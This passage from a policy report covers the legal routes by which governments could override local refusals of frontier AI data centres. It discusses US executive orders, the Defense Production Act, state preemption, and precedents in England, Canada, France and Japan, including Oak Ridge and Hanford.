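Congress could draw the same line for AI by giving a federal agency sole authority over the safety and security of frontier models, which would displace state rules on those subjects. Unless the statute also covered siting, a state could still block a data centre over electricity prices or water, which are among residents' most common objections. A ban would be more vulnerable in court if legislators had mainly discussed the dangers of AI when passing it, because the legislative record would resemble Vermont's.

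### An act of Congress for one project

The Mountain Valley Pipeline carries gas about 300 miles from West Virginia to Virginia. Its developer had a FERC certificate and had used eminent domain, but a federal appeals court repeatedly cancelled other federal permits the project needed. In June 2023 Congress put a section about this one pipeline into the Fiscal Responsibility Act, the deal that raised the federal debt limit. Section 324 approved all the outstanding federal authorisations and gave the Army Corps of Engineers 21 days to issue its permits. It also barred courts from reviewing those approvals. Opponents could still challenge the section itself, but only in a different appeals court.

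Opponents argued that Congress was deciding pending cases, which is the courts' job. The original appeals court halted construction in July 2023, and the Supreme Court lifted the halt within weeks. Gas began flowing in June 2024.

Section 324 is the strongest federal precedent for finishing a stalled project, but it dealt with federal permits and state decisions made under federal law, whereas the obstacle to a data centre is usually a local zoning vote. Congress could pass an act giving one company the right to build one campus regardless of zoning, but it would have to find the votes each time. The pipeline's supporters got their provision passed by putting it in a bill that few members felt able to defeat.

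### Federal land

The Constitution gives Congress power over federal property, and the Supreme Court described that power as "without limitations" in *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976). A county generally cannot use zoning to forbid an activity the federal government has authorised on its own land, even when a private company carries it out. In 1979, for example, an appeals court held that Ventura County, California, could not require Gulf Oil to get a county permit for drilling in a national forest.

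State environmental law is harder to avoid than zoning. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), about a quarry in a national forest, the Supreme Court assumed that federal law displaced state land-use planning there, but it still let the state require a permit to protect the environment. A data centre on a military base may therefore be exempt from county zoning but still need a state air permit for its generators.

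The federal government began offering land for frontier compute under President Biden. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the defence and energy departments to look for at least three sites each that companies could lease. It aimed for permits by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. Applicants had to describe the training they planned and how they would secure the site. The order also directed officials to favour places near communities "seeking to host AI infrastructure".

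President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but kept the idea of leasing federal land. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, directs the interior and energy departments to authorise sites and the defence department to lease suitable land on military bases. It requires them to consult industry but, unlike the revoked order, states no preference for willing communities. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

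### States that overrule their own localities

Overriding a local refusal is legally much simpler for a state than for Congress. Counties and cities are creations of the state, and the Supreme Court held in *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907) that the federal Constitution leaves a state free to change or withdraw their powers. The anti-commandeering doctrine, which protects states from Congress, gives counties no protection from their own state legislature. Some state constitutions limit the legislature through "home rule" clauses that guarantee cities some control over local affairs.

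West Virginia has used this power more bluntly than most states. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, a West Virginia law forbids counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centres "in any way". The law, House Bill 2014 of 2025, covers large projects that the state certifies. The legislature cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. A state with no responsibility for defence thus used national security to justify taking a planning decision away from its counties.

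Other states have taken smaller steps, which The Regulatory Review describes as setting deadlines for local permits, cutting the number of permits required or narrowing the reasons for rejecting one. Developers can also sue under existing state law, because cities may adopt moratoria only within the powers their state has given them. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* warns that the law limits how and for how long cities can use them. Developers have a weaker argument under the federal Constitution, because the Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a 32-month building moratorium did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

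The obstacle to more laws like West Virginia's is political. Christian Britschgi of *Reason* points out that state preemption has worked for housing because state lawmakers tend to be more pro-growth than local ones. But many states are joining the local opposition to data centres. New York's governor has imposed a temporary statewide moratorium, and Maine's governor vetoed one only because it lacked an exception for an already approved project. WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026) counts more than 200 bills on data centres across the 50 states in 2025, over 40 of which became law.

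### What presidents have ordered

Executive Order 14318, which the White House issued on 23 July 2025, is the main federal measure on data-centre construction. It creates a category of "Qualifying Project", and a project gets in by meeting any one of four conditions:

- The sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- The project adds more than 100 MW of electrical load.
- It protects national security.
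- The secretary of defence, the interior, commerce or energy has designated it.

The order defines a "Data Center Project" as one that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI, so every such project also meets the second condition. The $500 million threshold therefore matters mainly for related projects such as power plants, transmission lines and chip factories. The last two conditions are open-ended. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, notes that the order sets no criteria for designation by a secretary.

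A qualifying project may get loans, grants or tax incentives. It may also get a faster federal environmental review. Some projects may need no review, because the order presumes that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not trigger one. Agencies can put the project on a public dashboard with deadlines for federal permits. The order calls for the Environmental Protection Agency to change rules under the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act, which could affect permits that states issue.

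The order does not mention zoning, and MultiState concludes that it leaves state permits, local zoning and utility regulation in place. The law firm ArentFox Schiff agrees in *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition*, adding that federal support cannot create water or decide who pays for the grid.

Trump's order of 11 December 2025 on state AI laws went further towards preemption, but partly exempted data centres. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14365, 2025), set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told White House advisers to draft a bill to preempt such laws. The bill was not to preempt lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", except through "generally applicable permitting reforms". That exception leaves room for a broad permitting bill that also overrides state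 data-centre rules.

The exemption also applies only to the draft bill. Under the same order, states with "onerous" AI laws could lose some federal broadband money, and the Center for American Progress, cited by The Regulatory Review, noted that this part has no exemption for data centres. The part on lawsuits has none either. The order does not define a state AI law, so officials could try to treat a moratorium on AI data centres as one. To sue, they would still need a legal ground from elsewhere, because an executive order cannot create one.

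### The Defense Production Act

People who think a president could simply order a data centre built usually cite the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed the act during the Korean War with seven titles, one of which let the president requisition and condemn property. Congress let that title lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. Three of the seven titles remain in use.

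**Title I** lets the president require companies to put defence contracts first, and allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. A separate provision lets the president issue similar orders to increase domestic energy supplies. A priority order could move a data centre to the front of the queue for transformers if officials found that the project promoted national defence.

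**Title III** lets the government make or guarantee loans, buy goods, promise to buy them later, and pay for equipment in private plants.

**Title VII** contains the general provisions. It lets officials demand information from companies, a power that the Biden administration invoked in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest models. It also protects companies from liability for obeying a DPA order. Its definition of "national defense" includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", so designating frontier compute as critical infrastructure could help a president argue that the DPA covers it. The words "protection" and "restoration" fit an existing site better than a new one.

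#### The determinations of April 2026

On 20 April 2026 Trump signed five determinations under section 303, in Title III of the Defense Production Act. They cover coal, petroleum, natural gas, grid equipment and large-scale energy infrastructure. Some summaries described a broader scope, such as Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026), a local news blog post that added data centres in its headline.

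*Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (Federal Register, 2026) covers the manufacture and construction of large energy projects and other "energy-related infrastructure". It extends to engineering work, permitting, the purchase and preparation of sites, early-stage finance, manufacturing capacity and "enabling infrastructure". The president finds these to be "industrial resources, materials, and critical technology items essential to the national defense". The determination does not name data centres.

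A power plant for a data centre fits that wording easily. The data centre itself fits only if "energy-related" covers things that consume energy, a reading that would also include almost any factory. The wording also mentions permitting and site acquisition, but section 303 is a power to spend. The Energy Department may help a company pay for land or a permit application, but the county still decides whether to grant the permit.

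The determination on grid equipment, *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), may help data centres more because it covers transformers, substations, circuit breakers and transmission lines, all of which a large campus must obtain before it can run.

In all five documents, the president waived the usual preconditions for section 303, such as notifying Congress and waiting before spending. Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026) explains that the waivers speed up awards but provide no new money, and that Title III support may draw extra scrutiny to a controversial project. It also notes that the main DPA powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The administration has kept using Title III since then. On 8 October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart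 American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refining, and later that month Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported funding for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence and turned the act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The refinery and pipeline awards support that view. They show how freely an administration can spend under the act, but not whether it can use the act to overrule a county.

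#### Can a DPA order override state law?

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, thinks a Defense Production Act order can override state law. Its opinion of 3 March 2026, *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law*, arose from a dispute over an oil field off California. The operator, Sable Offshore, wanted to restart the field and its pipeline, and complained that state agencies were blocking it through new legislation, permit demands and delay over an easement in a state park.

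The opinion starts from the Supremacy Clause. When Congress authorises the president to command a company, a lawful command has the force of federal law. If state law forbids what the president has commanded, the company cannot obey both. On this reasoning, state law gives way even if the statute does not mention preemption. According to the opinion, a DPA order could also protect Sable from penalties under a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement.

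The opinion does not bind the courts. It accepts Sable's account of the facts without checking it, and it acknowledges that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress gave it. It notes that appeals courts disagree about when to presume that Congress meant to leave traditional state powers alone. Land use is one of the oldest such powers. National Law Review expects litigation in which much will depend on the exact wording of each order.

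Applying the opinion to a refused data centre would stretch it considerably. Sable already had wells and a pipeline, so an order to operate them made sense. Title I lets the president require work from companies that are capable of doing it, and a developer that has not built its data centre cannot supply computing. If the government instead ordered computing from a company with spare capacity elsewhere, the company could obey without building on the disputed land, so the order would not conflict with the county's zoning.

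A gas plant on the campus would be a better candidate, because the opinion concerned energy and, according to National Law Review, covers state obstacles to siting energy projects. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that a September order from Trump lets both departments use certain energy powers under the act independently, so more officials could try this. A power plant could then have federal backing while the county still forbids the data halls next to it.

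Overcash (2026), in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, argues that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoria and only needs to use them quickly. Government lawyers could make a respectable case that these tools cover pipelines and perhaps power plants, but to cover the data halls they would be relying on a reading of the Defense Production Act that no court is known to have adopted.

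### Bills in Congress

The main data-centre bills of 2026 would not give developers a federal right to build over a zoning refusal, and several would make building harder. Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Local Control Protection Act in June to protect local zoning decisions from developers' lawsuits. According to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026), it would also require developers to have a community benefit agreement before claiming federal tax incentives. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium on new data centres until Congress legislates on the dangers of AI.

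Bills that favour construction have been narrower or have stalled. Senator Tom Cotton's bill would reduce federal regulation of data centres that supply their own power. The Protect American AI Act would have limited lawsuits over data centres' environmental reviews, but the House Judiciary Committee pulled it from consideration. Republican Representative Thomas Massie opposed it because "no industry deserves special treatment under the law", the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. The House did pass a bill that would make state regulators consider whether data centres should pay for the electricity costs they create, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). The bill would leave that decision to the states.

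Congress came closer to broad preemption in 2025, when the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. Center for American Progress Action warned that the wording would cover data-centre permitting. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to state that presidents cannot use emergency powers to override local zoning of data centres. Such a clause would settle the argument over the Defense Production Act (DPA) in the counties' favour. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

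### A worked example: the county says no

Suppose a developer has agreed to buy 1,000 acres of private farmland for a 1 GW campus with its own gas plant. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, the campus would cost about $38 billion. The land is zoned for agriculture, and after a hearing the county board refuses to rezone it.

| Route | Available today for the data halls? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
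| Natural Gas Act, section 7(h) | No; needs a new statute | Take land for an interstate pipeline serving the gas plant |
| Federal Power Act, section 216 | No; needs a new statute | Approve a power line that the state refused, inside a designated corridor |
| Cell-tower rule | No; needs a new statute | If copied, make the county give evidence and written reasons |
| Federal control of a field | No; needs a new statute | If extended to AI safety alone, leave zoning in place |
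| Act for one project | No; needs a new statute | Grant this campus a right to build |
| Federal land | Yes, but on a different site | Avoid county zoning; state environmental permits remain |
| State preemption | Yes in West Virginia, for certified projects; most other states would need a new law | Remove the county's power to refuse |
| Executive Order 14318 | Yes | Provide finance and faster federal permits; the refusal stands |
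| DPA, Title I | Untested, and doubtful | Speed up equipment; possibly override state barriers to the gas plant |
| DPA, Title III | Yes for energy equipment; doubtful for the halls | Provide money; the refusal stands |

The project easily passes both numerical thresholds in Executive Order 14318, so the developer could have federal loans and a place on the permitting dashboard within months but still be unable to start building. If the federal government bought the farmland and leased it back, county zoning would probably no longer block the project. But federal officials can buy or condemn land only for purposes Congress has authorised, and using an existing military power to acquire a site for one company's commercial campus would invite a lawsuit.

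In West Virginia the developer would apply to the state for certification, and the board's vote would no longer count. In a state without such a law, the developer could lobby for one or challenge the refusal in a state court. The court would usually ask whether the board had followed its own procedures and had a rational basis for its decision. If the developer won, the court would probably order a new hearing before the same board.

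The federal route with the fewest legal doubts is for the developer to give up the farmland and lease part of a military base or an Energy Department site. This depends on such land being available near a strong grid connection. The developer would also have to start again with the federal government as landlord, which could set conditions in the lease. A developer who wanted to avoid those conditions would probably look for private land in a county willing to rezone it.

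## How other countries override local refusal

In England, a developer can appeal if the council refuses a project, and a minister can take over the appeal and approve the project without a new act of Parliament or emergency powers. Canada, France and Japan have their own ways to override local opposition. Canada has rarely used its strongest power in recent decades, and Japan first used the power described here in 2023.

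### England: the Planning Act 2008

English councils decide most planning applications, but under the Planning Act 2008 ministers decide whether to approve "nationally significant infrastructure projects", such as large power stations, ports and major roads.

A minister first drafts a national policy statement for a type of infrastructure, consults the public, submits the draft to Parliament for scrutiny and then adopts it. Ministers must then decide individual projects in line with the statement, unless that would break the law or the harm would outweigh the benefits. They may also disregard objections to the policy itself, such as a resident's argument that the country doesn't need power stations. The resident can still argue that a particular power station is too close to a school.

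The developer then applies to the Planning Inspectorate, a national agency, which has 28 days to accept or reject the application. The council no longer decides, but it can submit a report on local impacts that the minister must consider. Inspectors examine the project for up to six months, mostly in writing, and then have three months to write a recommendation. The minister has three more months to decide. Including a preparatory stage before the examination, the process takes about 16 months, and developers often spend longer than that preparing the application.

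A successful developer gets a development consent order, which can replace several other permits. The order can also include compulsory purchase powers if the project needs the land and there is "a compelling case in the public interest". Ordinary planning permission never includes these powers. Data-centre developers usually control their main site already, so they would want compulsory purchase mostly for cable routes and access roads.

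Opponents have six weeks to challenge the decision in the High Court, which reviews only its legality. In 2021 the court quashed the consent for a road tunnel near Stonehenge, partly because the minister had not properly considered alternatives. Ministers approved the tunnel again two years later, and a new government then cancelled it over the cost. In 2025 Parliament passed a law giving losing challengers fewer chances to try again.

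Ministers can also refuse projects, as the UK government did with a very large solar farm in November 2026 (Pattanaik, 2026, *UK government rejects $1bn Botley West solar farm proposal*).

### How data centres enter the national system

Until January 2026, a data-centre developer could apply only to the local planning authority, whatever the size of the project, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. New regulations let the developer ask a minister to move the project into the national system under section 35 of the Planning Act. The minister can agree, by issuing a direction, if the project is nationally significant. At least two campuses have moved. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, New Barn Road, Dartford* (2026) records a direction of 1 July for a site in Kent, and its *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026)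 records one of 2 December. A direction changes only who decides the application, so both developers still have to go through the examination.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) is open for consultation until 8 January 2027. A committee of MPs is also scrutinising the draft, and UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026) asks whether the proposed 100 MW threshold is right. The notice for the committee's first hearing, UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), mentions a "presumption of development consent" in the draft, which would put objectors at a disadvantage from the start.

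The draft may matter before ministers adopt it. When the government presented the regulations in November 2025, it said ministers could treat a published draft as relevant to any data centre already in the national system (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025).

The national system can also approve a campus and its power plant together, which the law firm Browne Jacobson considers an advantage. The firm also notes that the Planning and Infrastructure Act lets ministers move individual projects out of the system as well as into it.

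AI Growth Zones are a separate policy. *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), lists five zones, in places that could support more than 500 MW of data centres. Developers there get lower energy bills and faster grid connections, when getting permission to connect to the British grid can take years, but they still need planning consent. The law firm CMS reports in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* that the government also planned to give the zones "significant planning weight", which would make a refusal harder to defend.

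According to Clark and colleagues, national policy now requires every council in England to give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, both in local plans and when deciding applications. A council can still refuse an application, but an inspector or minister will apply the same policy on appeal.

Scotland runs its own planning system and has used its central powers more cautiously. The Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026) requires an environmental impact assessment for every new data centre above 50 MW. A direction issued a month earlier required planning authorities to notify Scottish ministers of all new data-centre applications.

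### Taking over refused applications: the Iver case

Ministers have mostly used an older route to approve data centres over local refusal. An applicant refused by the council can appeal, and a planning inspector normally decides. But a minister may "recover" the appeal and make the decision instead, after the inspector has held an inquiry and made a recommendation. Ministers can also "call in" an application before the council decides it. By July 2025 the government had approved three large data centres in the Green Belt, the land around cities where policy strongly discourages building, according to *Third Green Belt Hyperscale Data Centre Approved by Secretary of State*, a note by the barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building.

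The third was at Woodlands Park, a former landfill at Iver in Buckinghamshire, just west of London. The developer, Greystoke, first proposed three buildings with 147 MW of capacity. The Conservative government recovered the appeal over that scheme and dismissed it in October 2023. In March 2024 Greystoke proposed a smaller scheme of two buildings and 90 MW. Buckinghamshire Council refused it, and the new Labour government recovered the appeal in October 2024.

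The inquiry opened on 11 December 2024. The government published new national planning policy the next day, while the inspector was still hearing the case. The inspector recommended approval, and the housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, granted permission on 9 July 2025.

In the decision letter (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2025), Pennycook gave substantial weight to jobs, and significant weight to the need for data centres and the lack of other sites. Against the proposal, he gave significant weight to the damage to the landscape. Nobody at the inquiry disputed that the area around Slough, a major cluster of data centres, would need about 2,486 MW of extra capacity between 2024 and 2029. The parties disagreed only about how much weight that need should carry.

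The inspector had found that the site was important for containing urban sprawl. Pennycook disagreed and classified it as "grey belt", a recent category for Green Belt land that contributes less to such aims. He therefore gave no weight to the harm to the Green Belt. The letter does not mention national security or the CNI status that data centres had received ten months earlier.

#### The court challenge

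Foxglove, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and the environmental charity Global Action Plan challenged the permission in August 2025. They objected mainly to a decision that the project did not need an environmental impact assessment. Computer Weekly reports that the council and the Planning Inspectorate had reached the same conclusion, relying on Greystoke's assurances that the site would use very little water and would not harm local electricity supplies.

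The permission did not oblige Greystoke to keep those promises. On 19 January 2026, three days before the first hearing, the government admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that the court should quash the permission, according to *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026), a statement by the claimants' solicitors, Leigh Day. Greystoke continued to defend the permission without the government, and the judge let the claim proceed on all grounds.

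Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026) reports that in April Greystoke accepted that a contract with the council would have to make its environmental measures binding. The announcement mentions neither a final judgment nor an order quashing the permission. Oliver Hayes of Global Action Plan, quoted there, evidently expected the data centre to go ahead. He welcomed the commitments but complained that residents would still have to tolerate "being neighbours with Big Tech".

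Residents won enforceable conditions through the challenge, but it probably won't stop the project. The law firm Gowling WLG described the government's concession as procedural and saw no change in government policy on data centres. Even if the court had quashed the permission, the appeal would have gone back to ministers, who could have ordered an assessment and approved the scheme again.

At 90 MW, the project is also just below the proposed 100 MW threshold for the national system. Disputes over projects of this size may stay with councils, inspectors and recovered appeals, while the largest AI sites bypass the council.

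### Canada: a declaration by Parliament

In Canada, land use is mainly a matter for the provinces, which give municipalities their zoning powers. But section 92(10)(c) of the Constitution Act 1867, which has no equivalent in American law, lets the federal Parliament declare a "work" inside one province to be "for the general Advantage of Canada". This brings the work under federal jurisdiction without the province's consent.

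Legal scholars count about 470 such declarations, most of them for railways. Parliament also used the power for grain elevators and for nuclear facilities, where the declaration covers a whole class of works. A declaration can affect more than construction. In *Ontario Hydro v. Ontario* (1993), the Supreme Court held that federal labour law governed employees at Ontario's nuclear power stations because of the nuclear declaration.

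Canada's Parliament can bring a local work under federal authority by declaring it to be for the general advantage of Canada. A data centre would probably count as a work because it is a physical installation, and courts have generally let Parliament judge what benefits the country. A declaration alone would not get a data centre built, because Parliament would also need to pass siting rules that displaced the local ones. Municipalities have little power over subjects under federal authority. In *Rogers v. Châteauguay* (2016), the Supreme Court stopped a Quebec city from reserving land to block a phone company's antenna.

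The limits on the federal government's use of this power are mostly political. Provinces resent it because it lets Parliament take over their responsibilities at will. The Charlottetown Accord, a package of constitutional changes, would have required a province's consent to each declaration, but voters rejected it in a 1992 referendum. The power therefore remains legally intact, but using it on a data centre would bring the federal government into conflict with the province as well as the town.

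The Building Canada Act of June 2025 is more cautious. It lets the federal cabinet list a project as in the national interest, which assures the project in advance of its main federal approvals. A single minister then sets the conditions after consulting Indigenous peoples whose rights the project may affect. The government aims to complete the whole federal process within two years.

When cabinet chooses projects, it may consider whether they strengthen Canada's "autonomy, resilience and security", as well as their economic benefits, their likelihood of success, Indigenous interests and climate goals. A project doesn't have to meet any particular one of these criteria. If it falls within exclusive provincial jurisdiction, the province must consent in writing. The act does not cancel municipal zoning, so a local refusal of a data centre would stand, as it would under Trump's Executive Order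 14318.

### France: projects of major national interest

French mayors issue most building permits and local councils write the land-use plans, but the national government has long been able to step in for projects it considers important. The Green Industry Act of October 2023 added a status for such projects, the "project of major national interest" (*projet d'intérêt national majeur*).

The government grants the status by decree. Under the 2023 act, an industrial project can qualify if its purpose and scale make it particularly important for the ecological transition or national sovereignty. The state can then change the local plan to fit the project, after formally consulting the local authority. The prefect, who represents the state in each area, issues the building permit instead of the mayor. The decree can also recognise an overriding public interest, which makes it easier to exempt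 the project from the rules protecting wild species.

The 2023 act covers industrial projects and does not name data centres. Their inclusion depends on the economic simplification bill, which the government introduced in 2024. A joint committee of both chambers agreed a text in January 2026. It extends the status to very large data centres that are particularly important for the digital transition, the ecological transition or national sovereignty. The government had begun choosing locations before it had this power to override local plans. In February 2025, it announced 35 sites that it considered suitable for large data centres.

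To take land for a project with this status, the state still needs a declaration of public utility, normally issued after a public inquiry. French courts review these declarations more closely than English judges review a minister's planning judgement. Since a 1971 ruling about a new town near Lille, they have weighed a project's benefits against its disadvantages, including harm to private property and social and environmental damage, but they seldom block a major national project on this basis.

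### Japan: the Henoko base

The Japanese government is building an airfield for the US Marines at Henoko, on the coast of Okinawa, to replace their base at Futenma, which is surrounded by a city. The work requires filling in part of a bay, which under Japanese law needs the approval of the prefecture's governor. A governor gave it in 2013, but his successors tried to withdraw it, and in a 2019 referendum about 72% of Okinawan voters opposed the landfill.

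Shortly before the referendum, the government acknowledged that part of the seabed was too soft and would need tens of thousands of piles to strengthen it. In April 2020 the defence ministry's local bureau asked the prefecture to approve the changed design. The governor, Denny Tamaki, refused in November 2021. The bureau complained to the land minister, who cancelled the refusal in April 2022 and instructed Tamaki to approve the change. Critics objected that one part of the government was asking another to rule in its favour.

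The Supreme Court ruled against Tamaki in September 2023, reasoning that a governor may not refuse again for the same reasons once a minister has cancelled the first refusal. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the design was sound.

Tamaki still refused to approve the change. The minister then used "execution by proxy", a procedure in the Local Autonomy Act that lets the state take a decision in a governor's place. It applies only to tasks that national law has delegated to local government. The minister must convince a court that the governor is breaking the law, that there is no other remedy and that doing nothing would clearly and seriously harm the public interest. The High Court ordered Tamaki to approve the change by 25 December 2023. He refused, the minister approved it himself on 28 December, and work in the deeper part of the bay began two weeks later.

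Henoko is a poor model for overriding local refusal of a commercial data centre. Most city planning in Japan is a local government's own responsibility, not a delegated task, so execution by proxy would not apply to a typical planning refusal. The case is more useful for showing how long an override can take when a local leader refuses to cooperate. Even with a defence treaty supporting the project and court rulings in its favour, the government needed three years and eight months to get one design change approved.

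### The systems compared

| System | Who decides | What local bodies keep | Time | What courts can review | Security required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, Planning Act 2008 | Minister | Impact report; evidence to the examination | About 16 months from application | Legality | No |
| England, recovered appeal | Minister, after an inquiry | First decision; a case at the inquiry | 16 months at Iver, then at least eight in court | Legality | No |
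| Canada, declaratory power | Federal Parliament | Whatever federal law leaves them | As long as an act takes | Very little | No |
| Canada, Building Canada Act | Federal cabinet and a minister | Zoning; provincial consent in some cases | Two-year target | Legality, including consultation of Indigenous peoples | No, but cabinet may consider it |
| France, major national interest | Government by decree, then the prefect | A formal say before the plan changes | Varies by project | Legality; costs and benefits if the state takes land | No; sovereignty is one possible ground |
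| Japan, execution by proxy | Minister, after a court order | First decision; a defence in court | Three years and eight months at Henoko | Whether the conditions are met, before the state acts | No; serious harm to the public interest |

Litigation can delay a project even after central approval. In Ireland, the national planning body approved a data centre near Ennis in 2024, but litigation continued until the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2026 (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis*, 2026).

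### Whether central planning needs a security argument

None of the six routes for overriding local refusal legally requires the government to show that a project protects the country from adversaries. Pennycook approved Iver because of the jobs and computing capacity it would provide, and Japan's government won its dispute over Henoko, a military project, under a general law about delegated tasks.

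British ministers use security arguments anyway. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on the same day as the draft policy statement, argues that Britain cannot rely entirely on overseas data centres for the health service and defence. It says Britain needs 6 GW of capacity by 2030 to "protect our national interest", up from roughly 2 GW today. If that reasoning enters the final policy statement, it will become part of the official case for need, which objectors cannot reopen in decisions on individual sites. But the three Green Belt approvals came before the Covenant, so ministers did not need it to grant them.

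Most of the Covenant is about persuading residents. Developers of "strategic" data centres must agree a plan for local investment if they want extra government help, such as a quicker grid connection. Clark and colleagues note that the Covenant came amid growing local opposition. Ministers already had the legal power to overrule councils, but they still thought it worth offering residents something in return.

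Ministers don't need to cite national security to approve a site in England, but doing so could change how the system works. The Planning Act lets them keep evidence out of the public part of an examination if disclosing it would harm national security, and an appointed lawyer can then represent people who are not allowed to see it. Judges also tend to defer to ministers on security questions. If the government had defended Iver on security grounds and withheld the technical evidence, Foxglove might have found it much harder to discover that the environmental promises were not binding.

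Framing compute as a matter of national defence is more important in the United States than in Canada. A US president who wants to act alone has to rely on statutes tied to national defence, such as the Defense Production Act, while Canada's Parliament can declare a project to be for the country's general advantage without mentioning defence.

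## What happened at earlier strategic sites

During the Second World War, the US government cleared two very large sites for defence within months. Peacetime governments have also overridden residents for roads, airports and nuclear waste, though most of those projects went more slowly. Their histories run for decades, so they show both whether overriding residents worked at the time and what happened afterwards.

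### Oak Ridge and Hanford

The Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, needed isolated land with plenty of electricity. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran it, ordered the purchase of a valley near Knoxville, Tennessee, for enriching uranium. The site, later called Oak Ridge, covered 59,000 acres, and about 3,000 people lived there on some 1,000 farms, according to *Before Y-12*, a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, one of the plants there. Early in 1943 Groves picked a second site for making plutonium, around the small town of Hanford on the Columbia River in Washington State.

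According to *Basic Data on Land Acquisition* (1943), an Army data sheet, the main authority at Hanford was the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which let the secretary of war acquire property by purchase, gift, transfer or condemnation. Condemnation was fast because the government could take land before the price was settled. Once officials filed a "declaration of taking" in federal court and deposited their estimate of the land's value, it became federal property. Owners could still dispute the amount, but this did not delay work on the site.

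Residents had little idea why they had to give up their homes. Officials in Tennessee began posting notices on doors in November 1942 and gave people a few weeks to leave, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. A farmer named James Jett received a notice that the United States had taken possession of his 106.1 acres for the "Kingston Demolition Range". At Hanford, officials mentioned only a new military project. Because people outside the project didn't know what it was, they couldn't argue that another place would suit it better.

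The National Park Service's *About Hanford* says about 1,500 people lost their homes at Hanford, with 30 to 90 days' notice. The Atomic Heritage Foundation puts the number at about 2,300, perhaps because it counts more of the surrounding farmland. The Army also barred Native American tribes from land they had used for generations.

#### Compensation

The government paid for the land, but often too little. Families at Oak Ridge received about $45 an acre on average, and land prices in the surrounding counties jumped as soon as the news spread, according to a local memorial recorded in the Historical Marker Database. Most families accepted the offer, and a few went to court, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia.

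More owners resisted at Hanford. By March 1944 the government had bought only 683 of roughly 2,000 tracts directly and had filed to condemn about 1,200, according to the War Department's internal memorandum *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington* (1944). The National Park Service reports complaints that the appraisers were poorly trained and misjudged market values. Courts often doubled the payments, and some raised valuations "as high as 600 per cent". The Army brought in prisoners to pick the fruit that families had left behind. The harvest was exceptionally good, which angered owners further and led them to ask for more money.

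Low offers to landowners saved the government almost nothing relative to the Manhattan Project's total cost of about $2 billion. The Oak Ridge land cost about $2.7 million, at $45 an acre, and the Army first estimated that the Hanford land would cost $5.2 million. Land is also a very small part of the cost of a frontier data centre, so a developer could afford to pay landowners and neighbours far above the market price.

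#### Speed and aftermath

The secretary of war ordered the Hanford acquisition on 8 February 1943, according to the Manhattan District History's *Land Acquisition HEW*, the Army's official account. By mid-July the core of the site was empty. The first full-scale reactor started in September 1944, nineteen months after the order.

The law was only part of the reason. The Army also had ample money and priority for scarce materials, and no state or county could block the work by withholding a permit. The main check came from within the executive branch. According to the Department of Energy, the dispute worried President Roosevelt, and Groves answered that the work could not be done as well anywhere else in the country. The secretary of war relayed this to Roosevelt, and the acquisition continued.

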